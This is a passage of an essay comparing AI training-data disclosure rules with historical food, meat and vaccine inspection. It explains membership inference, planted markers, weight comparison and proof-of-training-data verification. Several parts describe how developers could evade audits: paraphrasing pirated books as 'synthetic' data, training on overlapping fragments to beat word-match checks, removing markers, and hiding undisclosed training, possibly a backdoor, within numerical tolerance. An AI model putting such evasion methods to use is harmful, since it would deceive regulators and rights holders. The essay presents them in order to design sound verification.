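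xAI's argument is strongest for specific licensed or purchased datasets and for the proportions in which a developer mixes them. It is weak for the broad facts that a developer crawled the web, used its customers' conversations, or trained on another model's output. For those, naming the category gives a rival little that it couldn't guess.

### The risk of being sued

Besides keeping information from rivals, AI developers have a legal reason not to disclose their training data. A developer who names a pirate library as a source gives authors evidence for a lawsuit, whereas a grocer who admitted putting chicory in his coffee might lose customers but faced no claim from chicory growers.

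The law on training is too unsettled for a developer to know what honest disclosure would cost. A federal judge in California ruled that Meta's training on books by 13 authors without their consent was fair use. Law360's *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say* reports that the writers asked for permission to appeal, citing conflicting rulings on the question. The Third Circuit has since ruled against a defunct legal research startup in a copyright case, stressing that the case was not about generative AI. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* nonetheless reports that lawyers expect the court's reasoning to be tested in AI cases almost immediately. Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement over pirated books shows how much a developer can lose.

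Trade secret law offers a developer little protection against the risk that disclosure will lead to damages for copying. In a footnote in *Monsanto*, the Supreme Court distinguished losing an edge over competitors from losing money because people learn something bad about the product. Damages owed to an author are the second kind of loss. A developer may well have secrets that deserve protection, but the fact that it copied a pirated book is unlikely to be one of them.

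A company that keeps its training data secret can be forced to disclose it once someone sues, because the other side can demand records. The answers may still be incomplete. In one copyright case, Meta identified only nine magazine issues, spread over 17 years, as training material. The judge said this "seems rather fanciful to me," according to Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful*. If a company gives a judge a doubtful answer, the public can't expect a fuller one on a web page that nobody checks.

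### Keeping part of it secret

Lawmakers can let AI developers use collective names, as food companies do with "natural flavors." The EU template already allows this for licensed data. But the law defines "natural flavors," and separate safety rules govern what a flavoring may contain. "Publicly available data" has neither safeguard, so a developer could use the phrase for pirated books that anyone can download. A law that allows collective names should define them and exclude from "publicly available data" anything the developer knows came from a pirate library.

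Reporting data sizes as ranges helps keep the proportions of a mixture secret. California and the EU both allow this, but the EU's ranges are too wide for a reader to learn much from them. Narrower ranges would still hide the exact proportions. If developers gave each broad category's share of the data to the nearest 10 percent, a reader would learn whether a model had trained mostly on synthetic text, but rivals would not learn the sources or the exact mix. Developers who consider the mix their main secret would object even to this, and they would have a stronger case than xAI has against the present law.

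The third solution is to give the details to a regulator in confidence. Since 2009 federal law has required tobacco companies to give the FDA ingredient lists for each brand, with protection for trade secrets. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the safety of the most powerful AI models, lets developers remove trade secrets from the documents they publish. They must describe the kind of information they removed, explain why, and keep the originals for five years. Sokhansanj calls such provisions a safety valve that reduces the risk of a takings claim but also somewhat reduces openness.

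Confidential filing would let the developer who licensed the repair manuals give the regulator the archive's name without revealing it to rivals. It would also hide the pirate library from authors unless the regulator could tell them. Oregon's drug price law lets officials publish a trade secret when that is in the public interest, PYMNTS reports, and the Ninth Circuit upheld the law two to one. But the First Circuit struck down a Massachusetts law that gave the state's health department similar discretion over cigarette ingredients. A safer rule would let the regulator answer narrow questions without publishing the list. For example, a novelist could ask whether a developer had used her book, and the regulator could say yes or no without naming any other source.

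## Testing a product against its label

A chemist could test a dairyman's milk without seeing his records, so secrecy did little to protect a dishonest dairyman. British food law relied on such tests from 1875. They worked because chemists knew roughly what genuine milk contained and could measure the effect of added water. Training data leave much fainter traces in a model, and some facts about the data that a label might include leave no trace at all.

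### From the shop to the court

The UK's Sale of Food and Drugs Act 1875 set out how officials should obtain food for testing. A health officer, inspector or police constable bought the food like any other customer, and a shopkeeper who refused to sell risked a £10 fine. After paying, the officer had to say that he wanted the food analyzed and offer to divide it into three sealed parts. The seller kept one, the officer kept another, and the third went to the public analyst, a chemist appointed by the local authority. The seller could therefore have his own chemist test the same food, and neither side could easily accuse the other of switching it.

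The analyst's certificate was enough to prove what the sample contained, unless the defendant wanted the analyst to testify. Magistrates could send disputed samples to the government laboratory at Somerset House in London. Private buyers could have food tested for a fee of up to ten shillings and sixpence, but Atkins found that they submitted very few samples.

Analysts reported their results every quarter, and local authorities passed them on to the Local Government Board, the ministry in charge. The Board's figures for England and Wales appear in Wellcome Collection's *Report of the Medical Officer of Health for London, City of*.

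| Period | Share of samples adulterated | Samples tested in the last year of the period |
|---|---|---|
| 1877–81 | 16.2% | 17,823 |
| 1882–86 | 13.9% | 23,596 |
| 1887–91 | 11.7% | 29,028 |
| 1892–96 | 10.6% | 45,555 |
| 1897–1901 | 9.0% | 67,841 |

In 1877 alone the share was 19.2 percent, according to Wellcome Collection's *Report of the Medical Officer of Health for Westminster*.

These percentages describe the samples officers chose to buy, which did not fairly represent what people ate. Milk rose from about 30 percent of all samples in 1877 to nearly half in 1910. Since sellers adulterated milk more than most foods, the shift probably hides some of the improvement. Results also varied by day. In the late 1890s, analysts condemned 17.7 percent of London's milk samples overall but 47.5 percent of those bought on Sundays, when dairymen evidently expected fewer inspectors. The London borough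 of Battersea began sampling more often on Sundays, and by 1911 the difference there had almost disappeared, with 12 of 105 Sunday samples adulterated compared with 55 of 530 on weekdays, according to Wellcome Collection's *Report on the health of the Metropolitan Borough of Battersea*.

Atkins gives two reasons to think the figures missed some fraud. Shopkeepers cheated their regular customers more than strangers, and an inspector was usually a stranger. Officers also screened milk with a lactometer, a float that measures density, and sent only the failures for analysis. Water makes milk less dense, but a dairyman could restore the density with sugar so that the watered milk passed.

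The definition of adulterated milk also changed. The Society of Public Analysts, founded in 1874, first wanted genuine milk to have at least 9 percent solids other than fat, then accepted 8.5 percent, and some of its members ignored both figures. Somerset House used a lower standard for fat than the analysts but raised it from 2.5 to 2.7 percent in 1894 and to 3 percent in 1899. The recorded fall in adulteration continued as that standard rose, so it was probably real, but nobody can say exactly how large it was.

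### How much water is in the milk

Milk consists of water, fat, and other solids, mainly sugar, protein and minerals. The other solids vary less from cow to cow than the fat does, so chemists used them to detect added water. Under regulations of 1901, reproduced by the Wellcome Library, a court presumed that milk with less than 8.5 percent of these solids was not genuine, unless the seller proved otherwise.

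Suppose a sample has 7.65 percent. Water contributes no solids, so if the milk started at 8.5 percent, the share of original milk in the sample is

7.65 / 8.5 = 0.90

and the other 10 percent is added water.

This is a minimum, because most milk starts above the legal limit. Milk arriving at the City of London's railway stations in 1910 averaged 8.79 percent. If the sample had started at that level, it would contain 13 percent added water. A dealer with milk of that quality could also add about 3 percent water and stay within the legal limit.

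The choice of baseline caused real trouble in court. In 1897 the vestry of St. James's, Westminster, the local authority, prosecuted a seller over milk sample No. 53. Three analysts each tested part of it, with these results, from the Wellcome Library:

| Analyst | All solids | Solids other than fat | Baseline for genuine milk | Added water |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dr. Edmunds, the public analyst | 10.94% | 8.25% | 12.5% solids in all | 12% |
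| The seller's analyst | 10.86% | 7.72% | 8.5% solids other than fat | At least 9% |
| The government laboratory | 10.87% | 8.20% | 8.5% solids other than fat | At least 3% |

Three analysts found added water in the milk but disagreed about how much, although their measurements of total solids almost matched. In *Report upon Milk Sample "No. 53"*, Edmunds explains that he and the government laboratory disagreed only because they compared the sample with different milk. He used good average milk, while the laboratory used the poorest that could pass as genuine. Edmunds complained that he learned the laboratory's baseline only after persistent questioning. The seller's analyst used the same baseline as the laboratory but counted more of the solids as fat, and so found three times as much added water as the laboratory did.

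Between 1875 and 1894 the Somerset House laboratory disagreed with the public analysts in about a quarter of the cases that reached it. Its record looks better for the year to March 1893. According to Hansard, the minister responsible told the House of Commons that, of 26 disputed samples that year, there were only two in which the laboratory had found no added water. But 119 members of the Society of Public Analysts had signed a letter objecting that the laboratory gave opinions on stale milk, which changes unpredictably as it decomposes. The laboratory tested sample No. 53 six weeks after Edmunds did.

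### Cheap tests, and how sellers adapted to them

A public analyst could test only a tiny fraction of the milk on sale. Stephen Babcock, a chemist at the University of Wisconsin, made it practical for buyers to test milk themselves. American creameries paid farmers by weight, regardless of fat content, so a farmer who watered or skimmed his milk earned as much per pound as an honest one. The Wisconsin Historical Society notes that this gave farmers no reason to produce better milk. American Heritage's *1890 One Hundred Years Ago* reports that honest farmers were giving up on the creameries.

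Babcock announced his test in May 1890. A worker mixed milk with sulfuric acid, which dissolves nearly everything except the fat, then spun the bottle so the fat rose into a narrow marked neck, where anyone could read off the percentage. This let creameries pay farmers for the fat in their milk. A hundred pounds of milk at 4 percent contains four pounds of fat. If the farmer adds ten pounds of water, the milk weighs more but still contains four pounds of fat, so he earns nothing extra and nobody has to prosecute him. The Local Government Board made much the same point when it wrote that the only way to end adulteration was "by rendering it unprofitable."

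Sellers also learned what the tests measured. British dealers moved from watering milk to "toning" it, which meant adding skimmed milk to rich milk until the mixture barely met the standard. A dealer with milk at 4 percent fat could make a quarter of the mixture skimmed milk and still have 3 percent, the legal minimum from 1901. Fat in milk arriving at the City of London's stations averaged 4.10 percent in 1904 and 3.17 percent in 1910, and the City's medical officer blamed toning in his report (Wellcome Collection). Part of the drop may have been seasonal, since he took many of the 1910 samples in June and dairies found it hardest to meet high fat standards in late spring. Even so, a medical officer in Islington doubted in 1908 that adulteration had fallen as much as detectable adulteration had.

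Mystin, a milk preservative, contained formaldehyde, peppermint to hide the smell, and sodium nitrite, which stopped the standard chemical test for formaldehyde from working.

A good test also does little good if officials stop running it. Shen and colleagues report that when the FDA randomly sampled products in 1994, 48 percent misstated their vitamin A and C content. The FDA and the US Department of Agriculture later stopped using random sampling to check labels.

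### How membership inference works

For a language model, the closest equivalent to the analyst's test is membership inference, a statistical test of whether a given item was in the training data, made by examining the model. The tester runs the text through the model and records the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. Averaging these gives a number called the loss:

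loss = −(1/n) × Σ log p(token | all the tokens before it)

where n is the number of tokens. A low loss means that the model predicted the text well. Training lowers the loss on the texts it uses, so a low loss suggests that the model may have trained on this one.

Low loss may also mean that the text is easy to predict. Any competent model will predict a standard legal notice better than a poem, whether or not it has trained on either. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) explains that tests based on loss alone therefore raise many false alarms. The tester needs a baseline, as the milk analyst did. In the most rigorous method, the Likelihood Ratio Attack, the tester trains many "shadow models" on similar data, some with the text and some without it, then checks which group's loss is closer to the real model's.

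Finally, the tester picks a cutoff and tries the method on texts already known to be in or out of the training data. The tester measures the share of training texts that the method correctly flags and the share of other texts that it wrongly flags. Because a false accusation is serious, researchers now prefer to judge methods at a very low false alarm rate, such as one in a thousand.

The test works worst on pretraining data, which is what most people want to know about. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) gives several reasons. The datasets are enormous, a model may train on a given text only once or twice, and an outsider can rarely assemble similar data for shadow models. Language is also repetitive, so a text outside the data may overlap heavily with one in it. Few outsiders could afford to train even one shadow model on the scale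 of a leading model, and companies that sell access to a model through a chat window usually don't reveal the probabilities the test needs.

### Error rates, and one novelist's book

Researchers often summarize a test's accuracy as the chance that a randomly chosen training text scores higher than a randomly chosen text that was not used in training. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. In 2025 a team led by Jamie Hayes of Google DeepMind ran the Likelihood Ratio Attack on models with up to a billion weights, using shadow models the team had trained. The attack scored below 0.7 under realistic conditions. Many results for individual texts varied so much between training runs that they were no better than coin flips.

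Fine-tuning data should be easier to detect, because there is less of it and developers often train on it several times. But in one comparison in *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models* (2026), the older methods that the paper tries to improve on scored only 0.56 to 0.59. At a setting that wrongly flagged 10 percent of other texts, they found 14 to 18 percent of the training texts. A control that ignored the model and looked only at the words in each text did no better than chance, which suggests that the two groups of texts were fairly matched. That check matters because flawed evaluations have held the field back, as Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues point out in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025). If the training texts are older than the others, for example, a test can appear to work by recognizing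 old writing.

To see what such error rates mean for one author, suppose 1,000 novelists each test a book, and 200 of the books were in the training data. The test flags 15 percent of those 200 books and 10 percent of the other 800.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the training data | 30 | 170 | 200 |
| Not in the training data | 80 | 720 | 800 |
| Total | 110 | 890 | 1,000 |

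Before the test, each novelist's book had a 20 percent chance of being in the data. A flag raises that chance to 30 in 110, or 27 percent, so 73 percent of the flags are wrong. *Provable Training Data Identification for Large Language Models* (2025) calls this share the false identification rate. It argues that average error rates guarantee nothing about any single text, and proposes methods to control the false identification rate instead.

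Repeating the test doesn't help her, since the same text and the same model give the same score. Other methods mostly analyze the same probabilities, so they tend to make the same mistakes. A lower rate of false alarms would help. If the test still found 30 of the books but wrongly flagged only 1 percent of the others, 30 of its 38 flags would be right, though it would still miss 170 books.

### When a model can recite a text

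A model that can continue a passage from a novel word for word may not have been trained on an exact copy of that passage. Liu and colleagues trained models with up to 2.8 billion weights from scratch, then gave each model the first 25 tokens of every document in its training data and checked whether it produced the next 25 exactly. They removed every exact copy of the completed passages from the training data and trained a new model on the rest. The new model still completed about 40 percent of the removed passages.

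Most of these passages had near-copies elsewhere in the data or shared shorter stretches with other documents. Others were predictable, such as sequences that count upward. A stricter filter that also removed partial matches cut the share to about 1 percent. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), which repeated the experiment with a different model, found that many of the passages a model could complete were software licenses and other boilerplate.

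Liu and colleagues then produced the effect deliberately. They fine-tuned models on data that shared no run of words longer than a set length with a chosen text, and the models still learned to complete the text. One method is to train on many short, overlapping fragments. Shen and colleagues warn that developers could use such methods to evade any disclosure rule that defines inclusion by matching runs of words.

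The warning is fair, but a developer needs the text to use the trick, and most people would say that a developer who cut up a novel and trained on the pieces had used the novel. The experiment is a bigger problem for ordinary label checks, because the result can depend on how long a match has to be. To check whether test questions had leaked into their training data, OpenAI looked for matches of 50 characters for GPT-4, while Meta looked for matches of eight tokens for Llama 3. Like the milk analysts, two honest testers could examine the same data and report different results.

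A longer recitation is much stronger evidence than 25 tokens. In 2025 researchers led by A. Feder Cooper reported that Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorized almost all of the first *Harry Potter* book, which chance can't plausibly explain. But that doesn't show whether Meta got the text from a licensed copy, a pirate library or thousands of quotations on the web. Most books are also far less famous, and the model had memorized little of most of the books the researchers tested.

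### Testing a whole dataset

Weak evidence about single texts can add up. A score of 0.58 means, if the scores follow a bell curve, that training texts score about 0.29 standard deviations higher than other texts on average. For one text, that difference disappears in the noise. If a tester compares the average of 1,000 suspect texts with the average of 1,000 similar texts that could not have been in the data, the difference is more than six times the standard error, far too large to be luck. With 100 texts in each group it is only about twice the standard error. (Both figures assume that the texts are independent of one another, which chapters of one novel are not.)

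In 2024 Pratyush Maini and colleagues used this idea to tell training data from held-out data across many parts of the Pile, a public dataset, with no false positives. A newspaper with a large archive could try the same test, but it would have difficulty finding similar texts that the model had not trained on. Articles published after the model's training ended differ in subject and vocabulary, and with thousands of articles even a slight difference would look like proof that the model had trained on the archive. Unpublished drafts would be better, if the newspaper had kept enough of them and they read like the finished articles.

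In 2023, Yonatan Oren and colleagues published a neater test for whether a model has trained on a benchmark. The order of questions in most benchmarks is arbitrary, so a model that gives the published order a higher probability than nearly all random shufflings has probably trained on the file. The test worked on a model with 1.4 billion weights and on benchmarks of only 1,000 questions, but a developer who shuffled the questions before training would defeat it.

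Neither test measures amounts. *Provable Training Data Identification for Large Language Models* notes that one method for estimating how much of a dataset a developer used requires training reference models, which is impractical for large-scale pretraining. An outsider can't confirm that a model's data were 10 percent synthetic in the way a chemist could report that milk was 10 percent water.

### Planted markers

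Writers and publishers can make copying easier to detect by planting a marker in their text in advance. Germany took a similar approach in 1897, when it required margarine makers to add sesame oil so that a simple color test could expose margarine sold as butter.

A publisher can test whether a model trained on its web pages by generating 1,000 random strings of the same length, choosing one by lot to hide in the pages, and keeping the other 999 private. It later measures the model's loss on all of them. If the model never trained on the pages, the published string has exactly a 1 in 1,000 chance of having the lowest loss. The publisher doesn't need shadow models or similar articles for comparison, because the unused strings provide the baseline. In 2024 Jie Zhang and colleagues argued that ordinary membership inference can't prove that a model trained on someone's data, because its true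 false alarm rate is unknown, and recommended random markers as one sound alternative.

The statistics are sound, but they work only if the marker leaves a trace in the model. Matthieu Meeus and colleagues planted made-up sentences in books before training a model with 1.3 billion weights. Medium-length sentences repeated 100 times were undetectable, while detection of long ones repeated 1,000 times scored about 0.75. Developers routinely delete repeated passages to clean their data, which would remove many such markers even if no one intended to cheat. A developer who knew about the markers could also filter them out deliberately, as the makers of Mystin defeated the formaldehyde test. Markers can't help with books already on the web without them.

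AI companies can mark their own models' output by slightly favoring some words. In 2024 Tom Sander and colleagues found that a model fine-tuned on such text picks up the bias. They could detect it with high confidence even when only 5 percent of the training text was marked. If the maker of Quill, the commercial chatbot in the LeaseHelper example, had marked Quill's answers, it might be able to show that LeaseHelper was trained on them.

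### Testing for a base model

The most reliable tests detect inherited weights. Developers set a model's weights to random numbers before training. Two models that start from different random numbers end up with weights that don't closely match, even if their designs and training data are identical. Fine-tuning usually changes each weight only slightly. If two models' weights match closely, one almost certainly came from the other, or both came from the same base model.

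Sally Zhu and colleagues turned this into a formal test in 2025. A network's calculating units can be rearranged without changing what it does, and if two models were trained separately, no arrangement of one should match the other especially well. The tester shuffles one model's units many times and checks whether its original order matches the other model better than the shuffled versions do. This uses the same logic as the publisher's random strings and gives an exact false-alarm rate. Zhu and colleagues compared all 210 pairs of 21 public models and correctly identified every related pair. They also devised a second test for models that someone has disguised by rearranging their units.

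A shared quirk can be enough to show that one model was copied from another. In 2024 users accused a group at Stanford of copying its image-reading model, Llama3-V, from a Chinese model called MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5. The Chinese developers pointed out that both models could read ancient characters on bamboo strips, a skill they had taught theirs from unpublished scans, and that both made the same mistakes. Two of the Stanford developers apologized, and the group withdrew the model. The scans had served as an unintended marker.

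Outsiders can compare weights only if they have them, and Cursor doesn't publish those of Composer 2. Fynn identified its base model from a name left in the network traffic. If Cursor had changed the name, outsiders would have had to rely on similarities in the answers, which are weaker evidence because models trained on the same web pages can give similar answers. Comparing weights also doesn't work for a model trained from scratch on another model's answers, since it inherits no weights.

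### Claims that something was left out

Many of the statements people most want from developers are that their training data contains no pirated books, personal information, or benchmark questions. Food chemists faced similar claims. They could show that sweets contained no terra alba above their test's detection limit because they knew what they were looking for and the test rarely missed it.

The tests for training data miss most of the works that were used. Of the 890 novelists whose books were not flagged, 170 had books in the data. A novelist's chance of being included falls only from 20 percent to 19 percent when the test doesn't flag their books, so passing it is little evidence that the developer left them out. Shen and colleagues consider it very difficult to verify that a developer has reported all its data unless the tester knows which items to try. Finding one pirated book in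 the data would disprove a company's claim to have used none, but proving the claim would mean ruling out millions of titles.

The third premise of the case for labeling is that someone can check a label against the product or its maker. When the tester has only the product, whether this premise holds therefore depends on the claim. Outsiders can often check a stated base model if both sets of weights are public. They can sometimes show that a developer used a particular dataset, especially one that contains markers. They can almost never confirm that a developer left something out. California's AB 2013 does not require developers to disclose the base model, which is the item outsiders can check best. An inspector would need the developer's records to check most of what the law does require.

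## Inspecting the place of manufacture

Officials enforcing the U.S. *Federal Food and Drugs Act of 1906* could buy a jar of jam and test it, but they had no right to enter the factory that made it. The Act has sections on chemical examination and seizure but none on entry. Harvey Wiley's inspectors visited factories only when the owner let them in. Separate laws on vaccines and meat gave inspectors far more access.

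### Factories that could refuse

Under the 1906 Act, an inspector could do little about a filthy plant even if the owner let him in. Slocum, who headed the FDA's microbiology division, explains in *Food Sanitation* (1956) that the Act applied only once a product had been shipped or offered for shipment. The government then had to find contamination in a sample, and chemists often couldn't. Filtering or pasteurizing a food can remove the evidence of contact with filth.

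The 1938 Act solved this by treating food as adulterated if someone had prepared it "under insanitary conditions whereby it may have become contaminated with filth." An inspector's testimony and photographs could then prove the case without a laboratory result. Slocum describes the inspector's job as measuring the distance between the filth and the food, in space, time and opportunity.

Congress was less careful in drafting the power to inspect factories. Section 704 of the 1938 Act let inspectors enter a factory "after first making request and obtaining permission" from the owner, while another section made it a crime to refuse. Ira Cardiff, president of a company that processed apples in Yakima, Washington, refused. A trial court fined him $300 plus costs, according to the official notice *Alleged refusal to permit factory inspection*.

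The U.S. Supreme Court decided the case as *United States v. Cardiff* (1952). The Justice Department argued that factory visits uncovered about 80 percent of violations and that the FDA had too few inspectors to rely on random samples. Justice William Douglas replied that this might be true, but the statute still made no sense, because it gave a manager the right to refuse permission and then punished him for refusing. An appeals court had read the Act as punishing only owners who gave permission and then withdrew it. Douglas rejected that reading too, because nobody could tell how long a permission lasted or which visits it covered, so the law still didn't give the fair warning required of a criminal statute.

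For the next eight months inspectors again depended on consent. A congressman who proposed a fix pointed out that the dirtiest plants were the most likely to refuse. In August 1953 Congress stopped requiring inspectors to ask permission and instead required them to show credentials and a written notice, according to the amendment notes in the U.S. Code. Inspectors also had to keep the visit within reasonable limits and leave the manager a written report of any unsanitary conditions.

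The FDA gained access to drug makers' records in 1962. Lehnhard (1973), in *A Legislative History of the Federal Food, Drug and Cosmetic Act*, explains that the FDA could now define good manufacturing practices and treat a drug made any other way as adulterated. Pills with no defects could therefore be illegal because of how the company made them. The FDA also had to inspect every drug plant at least once every two years. The U.S. Code's *Inspection* (2018) lets inspectors of drug plants examine "records, files, papers, processes, controls, and facilities," but not financial data, prices or most research.

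The Constitution limits these powers. In 1978 the Supreme Court held that workplace safety inspectors generally need a warrant if the owner refuses them entry, with an exception for closely regulated industries. In 2015 it struck down a Los Angeles rule that made hotels show guest records to police on demand, and said it had applied the exception only to liquor, guns, mining and junkyards. The Court is unlikely to add AI development soon. A developer could probably insist on a warrant or some other neutral review first, which would delay an inspection more often than prevent it.

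### Meat inspectors in the plant

Under an 1891 law, federal inspectors in Chicago's slaughterhouses checked only the animals at the time of killing. After *The Jungle* appeared, President Roosevelt sent two men to see how the meat was handled after slaughter. Their report, *Conditions in Chicago Stock Yards* (Reynolds and Neill, 1906), describes workers mixing stale scraps from a dirty floor into barrels of fresh meat. It also describes a table of leathery cooked scraps, pigskin and bits of rope, which the man in charge said would become "potted ham."

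The cans nevertheless carried a label stating that their contents had been inspected under the 1891 Act, with "Quality guaranteed" below. Reynolds and Neill objected that the inspectors knew nothing about what was in the cans. An audit certificate for a model's pretraining data could mislead buyers in the same way if the developer then fine-tuned the model on unaudited data.

The 1906 meat law extended inspection to every stage. The current version, in the U.S. Code's *Examination of carcasses brought into slaughtering or packing establishments*, gives inspectors access "at all times, by day or night," to every part of a plant. They stamp sound products "Inspected and passed" and condemn the rest. If a plant doesn't destroy condemned meat, the Secretary of Agriculture can withdraw its inspectors, and without them the plant can't ship meat across state lines.

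Inspectors in the plant could see rope and rot, but they could not see bacteria or the worm that causes trichinosis, and the government had begun to phase out microscope checks for the worm in 1902. In 1993, undercooked hamburgers contaminated with *E. coli* killed four children. Three years later, the Department of Agriculture began requiring plants to identify each hazard, set limits such as a minimum cooking temperature, and keep records for inspectors to check. It also added bacterial tests, so inspectors already in the plants came to rely on records and laboratories as well as their eyes.

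Roosevelt wanted packers to pay a fee for each animal, which he said would never exceed eight cents. He warned that otherwise a later Congress could defeat the law by underfunding inspection once the public had lost interest. The House Agriculture Committee made taxpayers pay instead. Roosevelt complained to James Wadsworth, the committee's chairman, that Wadsworth's version would "minimize the chance of rooting out the evil in the packing business" (*Letter from Theodore Roosevelt to James Wolcott Wadsworth*).

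*Playing the Defense* (Newman, 2024) argues that the large Chicago packers failed to stop the law and then reshaped it to suit themselves. They got free inspection and a government stamp that reassured customers. The department could shut a small plant out of interstate trade by declining to send an inspector, and the sanitary rules cost small firms more because their buildings needed more work. Newman reports that the number of interstate packers fell from 923 in 1906 to 300 in 1910, while Armour & Co.'s profits rose from 6 percent of its net worth to more than 9 percent.

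Newman is a fellow of the Mises Institute, which opposes most regulation, and he draws heavily on a packers' trade journal. He also writes that the department was inspecting more plants in these years, which is hard to reconcile with such a steep fall. His account of who shaped the funding is more convincing, and Roosevelt's letter supports it. But other businesses besides the large packers also wanted inspection. *The Rise of the Chicago Packers and the Origins of Meat Inspection* (Libecap, 1992) traces the 1891 law partly to local slaughterhouses and farmers who feared the Chicago firms.

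### Licenses for vaccine and serum makers

In 1901 thirteen children in St. Louis died of tetanus after doctors treated them with diphtheria antitoxin. The city health department made the antitoxin from the blood of horses, including one named Jim. Jim caught tetanus and was put down, but according to the FDA, two officials allowed some of his contaminated serum to be distributed. Some of the bottles carried the date of an earlier, clean bleeding. Soon afterward contaminated smallpox vaccine killed nine children in New Jersey.

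The physician W. R. Inge Dalton told a meeting recorded in *New York Medical Jurisprudence Society* (1902) that the distrust was more alarming than the deaths. He feared that many more children would die of diphtheria unless doctors could assure parents that the antitoxin was pure.

In July 1902, Congress passed the Biologics Control Act. It required makers of vaccines, serums and similar products sold across state lines to obtain a license every year, as USP's *1902 Biologics Control Act* explains. A federal laboratory enforced the law. Later regulations required an inspection of the premises and tests of the products before each renewal. One serum producer, defending its prices in *The Alleged Serum Trust*, noted that it could lose its license over faulty staff or equipment as well as a faulty product.

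A laboratory test would probably have caught Jim's serum, but a doctor with one bottle couldn't run that test, and testing a bottle uses it up. A clean result for one bottle is evidence about the others only if they all came from the same bleeding. Testing therefore depended on accurate records, and in St. Louis the dates on the bottles were wrong. The Act also didn't cover a city laboratory that gave serum only to its own residents, because the laboratory wasn't selling across state lines.

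| | Food after 1953 | Meat after 1906 | Vaccines and serums after 1902 |
|---|---|---|---|
| When inspectors come | Now and then; about one plant in ten each year in the mid-1950s | Whenever the plant operates | Before the license is renewed |
| What a maker needs before selling across state lines | Nothing | An inspector's stamp | A license |
| What officials can do about a bad plant | Go to court | Condemn the meat or withdraw the inspectors | Revoke the license |

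In each case, lawmakers regulated how a product was made when tests on the finished product could not show enough. They went furthest with serum, where a single bad batch could kill people.

### What an AI inspector would examine

Tests on a finished model reveal little about its training data, so the case for inspecting the manufacturing process is at least as strong for AI as for food and drugs. For example, an inspector could learn more about the training data of LeaseHelper, the invented chatbot for tenants, by visiting the company than by testing the chatbot.

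| Record | What it could show | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Data inventory, with the source, date and license of each dataset | Who sold the company 40,000 leases | Whether the seller had the right to sell them |
| Filtering code | Whether the company tried to remove tenants' names | How many names got through |
| Training logs and saved copies of the model | Which data the model processed, and how often | Any training that the company didn't log |
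| Fine-tuning data and reward code | That the company rewarded answers promoting its mediation service | How much this changes the advice a tenant gets |

The inspector could fill some of these gaps by testing the process. For example, running 1,000 made-up leases through the filter would show what share of names it misses. The most important discovery might be the reward for promoting mediation, which the California and EU summaries would leave out. A tenant could use LeaseHelper for months without suspecting that this reward exists, but it might take up only a few lines of code.

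The drug rule of 1962 suggests how to deal with companies that keep no record of their training data. If the law required an inventory and treated a model trained without one as adulterated, a company would gain nothing by staying ignorant.

### Records a developer can't quietly rewrite

An inspector who arrives a year after training has to trust that the developer hasn't edited the records. Hash functions partly solve this problem by turning each file into a short fingerprint that changes if even one letter of the file is edited. A developer can deposit fingerprints with a regulator during training without revealing the files, then hand over the files if there is an inspection, so the inspector can check that they match.

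In 2023 Dami Choi, Yonadav Shavit and David Duvenaud built on this idea in a method they called proof-of-training-data. In outline, it works as follows:

1. Before training, the developer deposits fingerprints of the data and code. Those fingerprints determine the random starting weights and the order of the data, so the developer can't choose either to suit a false story.
2. During training, the developer regularly saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, and deposits its fingerprint.
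3. Later, a verifier picks some intervals between checkpoints, repeats the training for each with the recorded data, and compares the result with the next checkpoint.

If the developer falsified a share *f* of the intervals and the verifier rechecks *k* of them at random, the chance of picking at least one false interval is

1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*

Suppose 5 percent of 1,000 intervals are false. Rechecking 20 gives a 64 percent chance of picking at least one false interval. Rechecking 60 raises the chance to about 95 percent and uses 6 percent of the computing used in the original training. A large hidden source, such as a pirate library, should be easier to catch, because the data is in random order and the books would be scattered across nearly every interval.

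The verifier can also run a check that takes less compute. A model predicts text unusually well just after training on it, and the advantage fades as training continues. Membership inference on a finished model is usually done too late to detect this, but a verifier with checkpoints can test one saved just after the model trained on the text.

Different chips round numbers slightly differently, so two honest training runs drift apart and the verifier has to allow for some mismatch. A developer might hide a little undisclosed training within that allowance, perhaps enough to plant a backdoor. In 2024 Megha Srivastava, Simran Arora and Dan Boneh showed that a developer can record how its chips rounded, so that an auditor with a different type of chip gets exactly the same weights. They did this with a version of GPT-2 that has fewer than 200 million weights, and today's leading models are thousands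 of times larger.

Dishonest developers may also find new ways to cheat. An earlier scheme, proof-of-learning, appeared in 2021, and by the next year other researchers had forged records for it using less computing than real training takes. Choi and colleagues designed their method to catch the attacks known at the time, but it may miss new ones. Reinforcement learning is harder to recheck because the developer would also have to save all the attempts the model made during training.

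Even perfect records would not rule out deception. A fingerprint proves that a file hasn't changed since the deposit, but the file may have been misleading from the start. A developer could have another model paraphrase pirated books, train on the paraphrases, and truthfully log them as synthetic data. The developer could also train the model further after the last checkpoint, so the verifier has to confirm that customers are using the weights it checked.

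The verifier also needs to see the data. In principle, a developer could avoid sharing the data by using a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a calculation was done correctly without revealing its inputs. In 2024 one such system needed about 15 minutes to prove a single training step for a model with 10 million weights, and large models train for many thousands of steps.

### Inspections ordered by courts

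Outsiders have already inspected some developers' training data through copyright lawsuits. In 2024 OpenAI and a group of authors suing it in California agreed that the authors' experts could read the data in a secure room at OpenAI's San Francisco office, on a computer with no internet connection. The experts had to sign a confidentiality agreement and leave recording devices outside. They could take notes but not copy the data into them.

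*The New York Times* and other newspapers suing OpenAI in New York searched the company's data on two virtual machines it provided. By mid-November 2024 they had spent more than 150 hours searching. Then OpenAI's engineers erased programs and search results stored on one of the machines. OpenAI recovered most of the files but not their original names and folders, so the newspapers couldn't use the recovered files to show where OpenAI had used their articles. The newspapers' lawyers said they had no reason to think the erasure was deliberate, and OpenAI blamed a change that the newspapers had requested.

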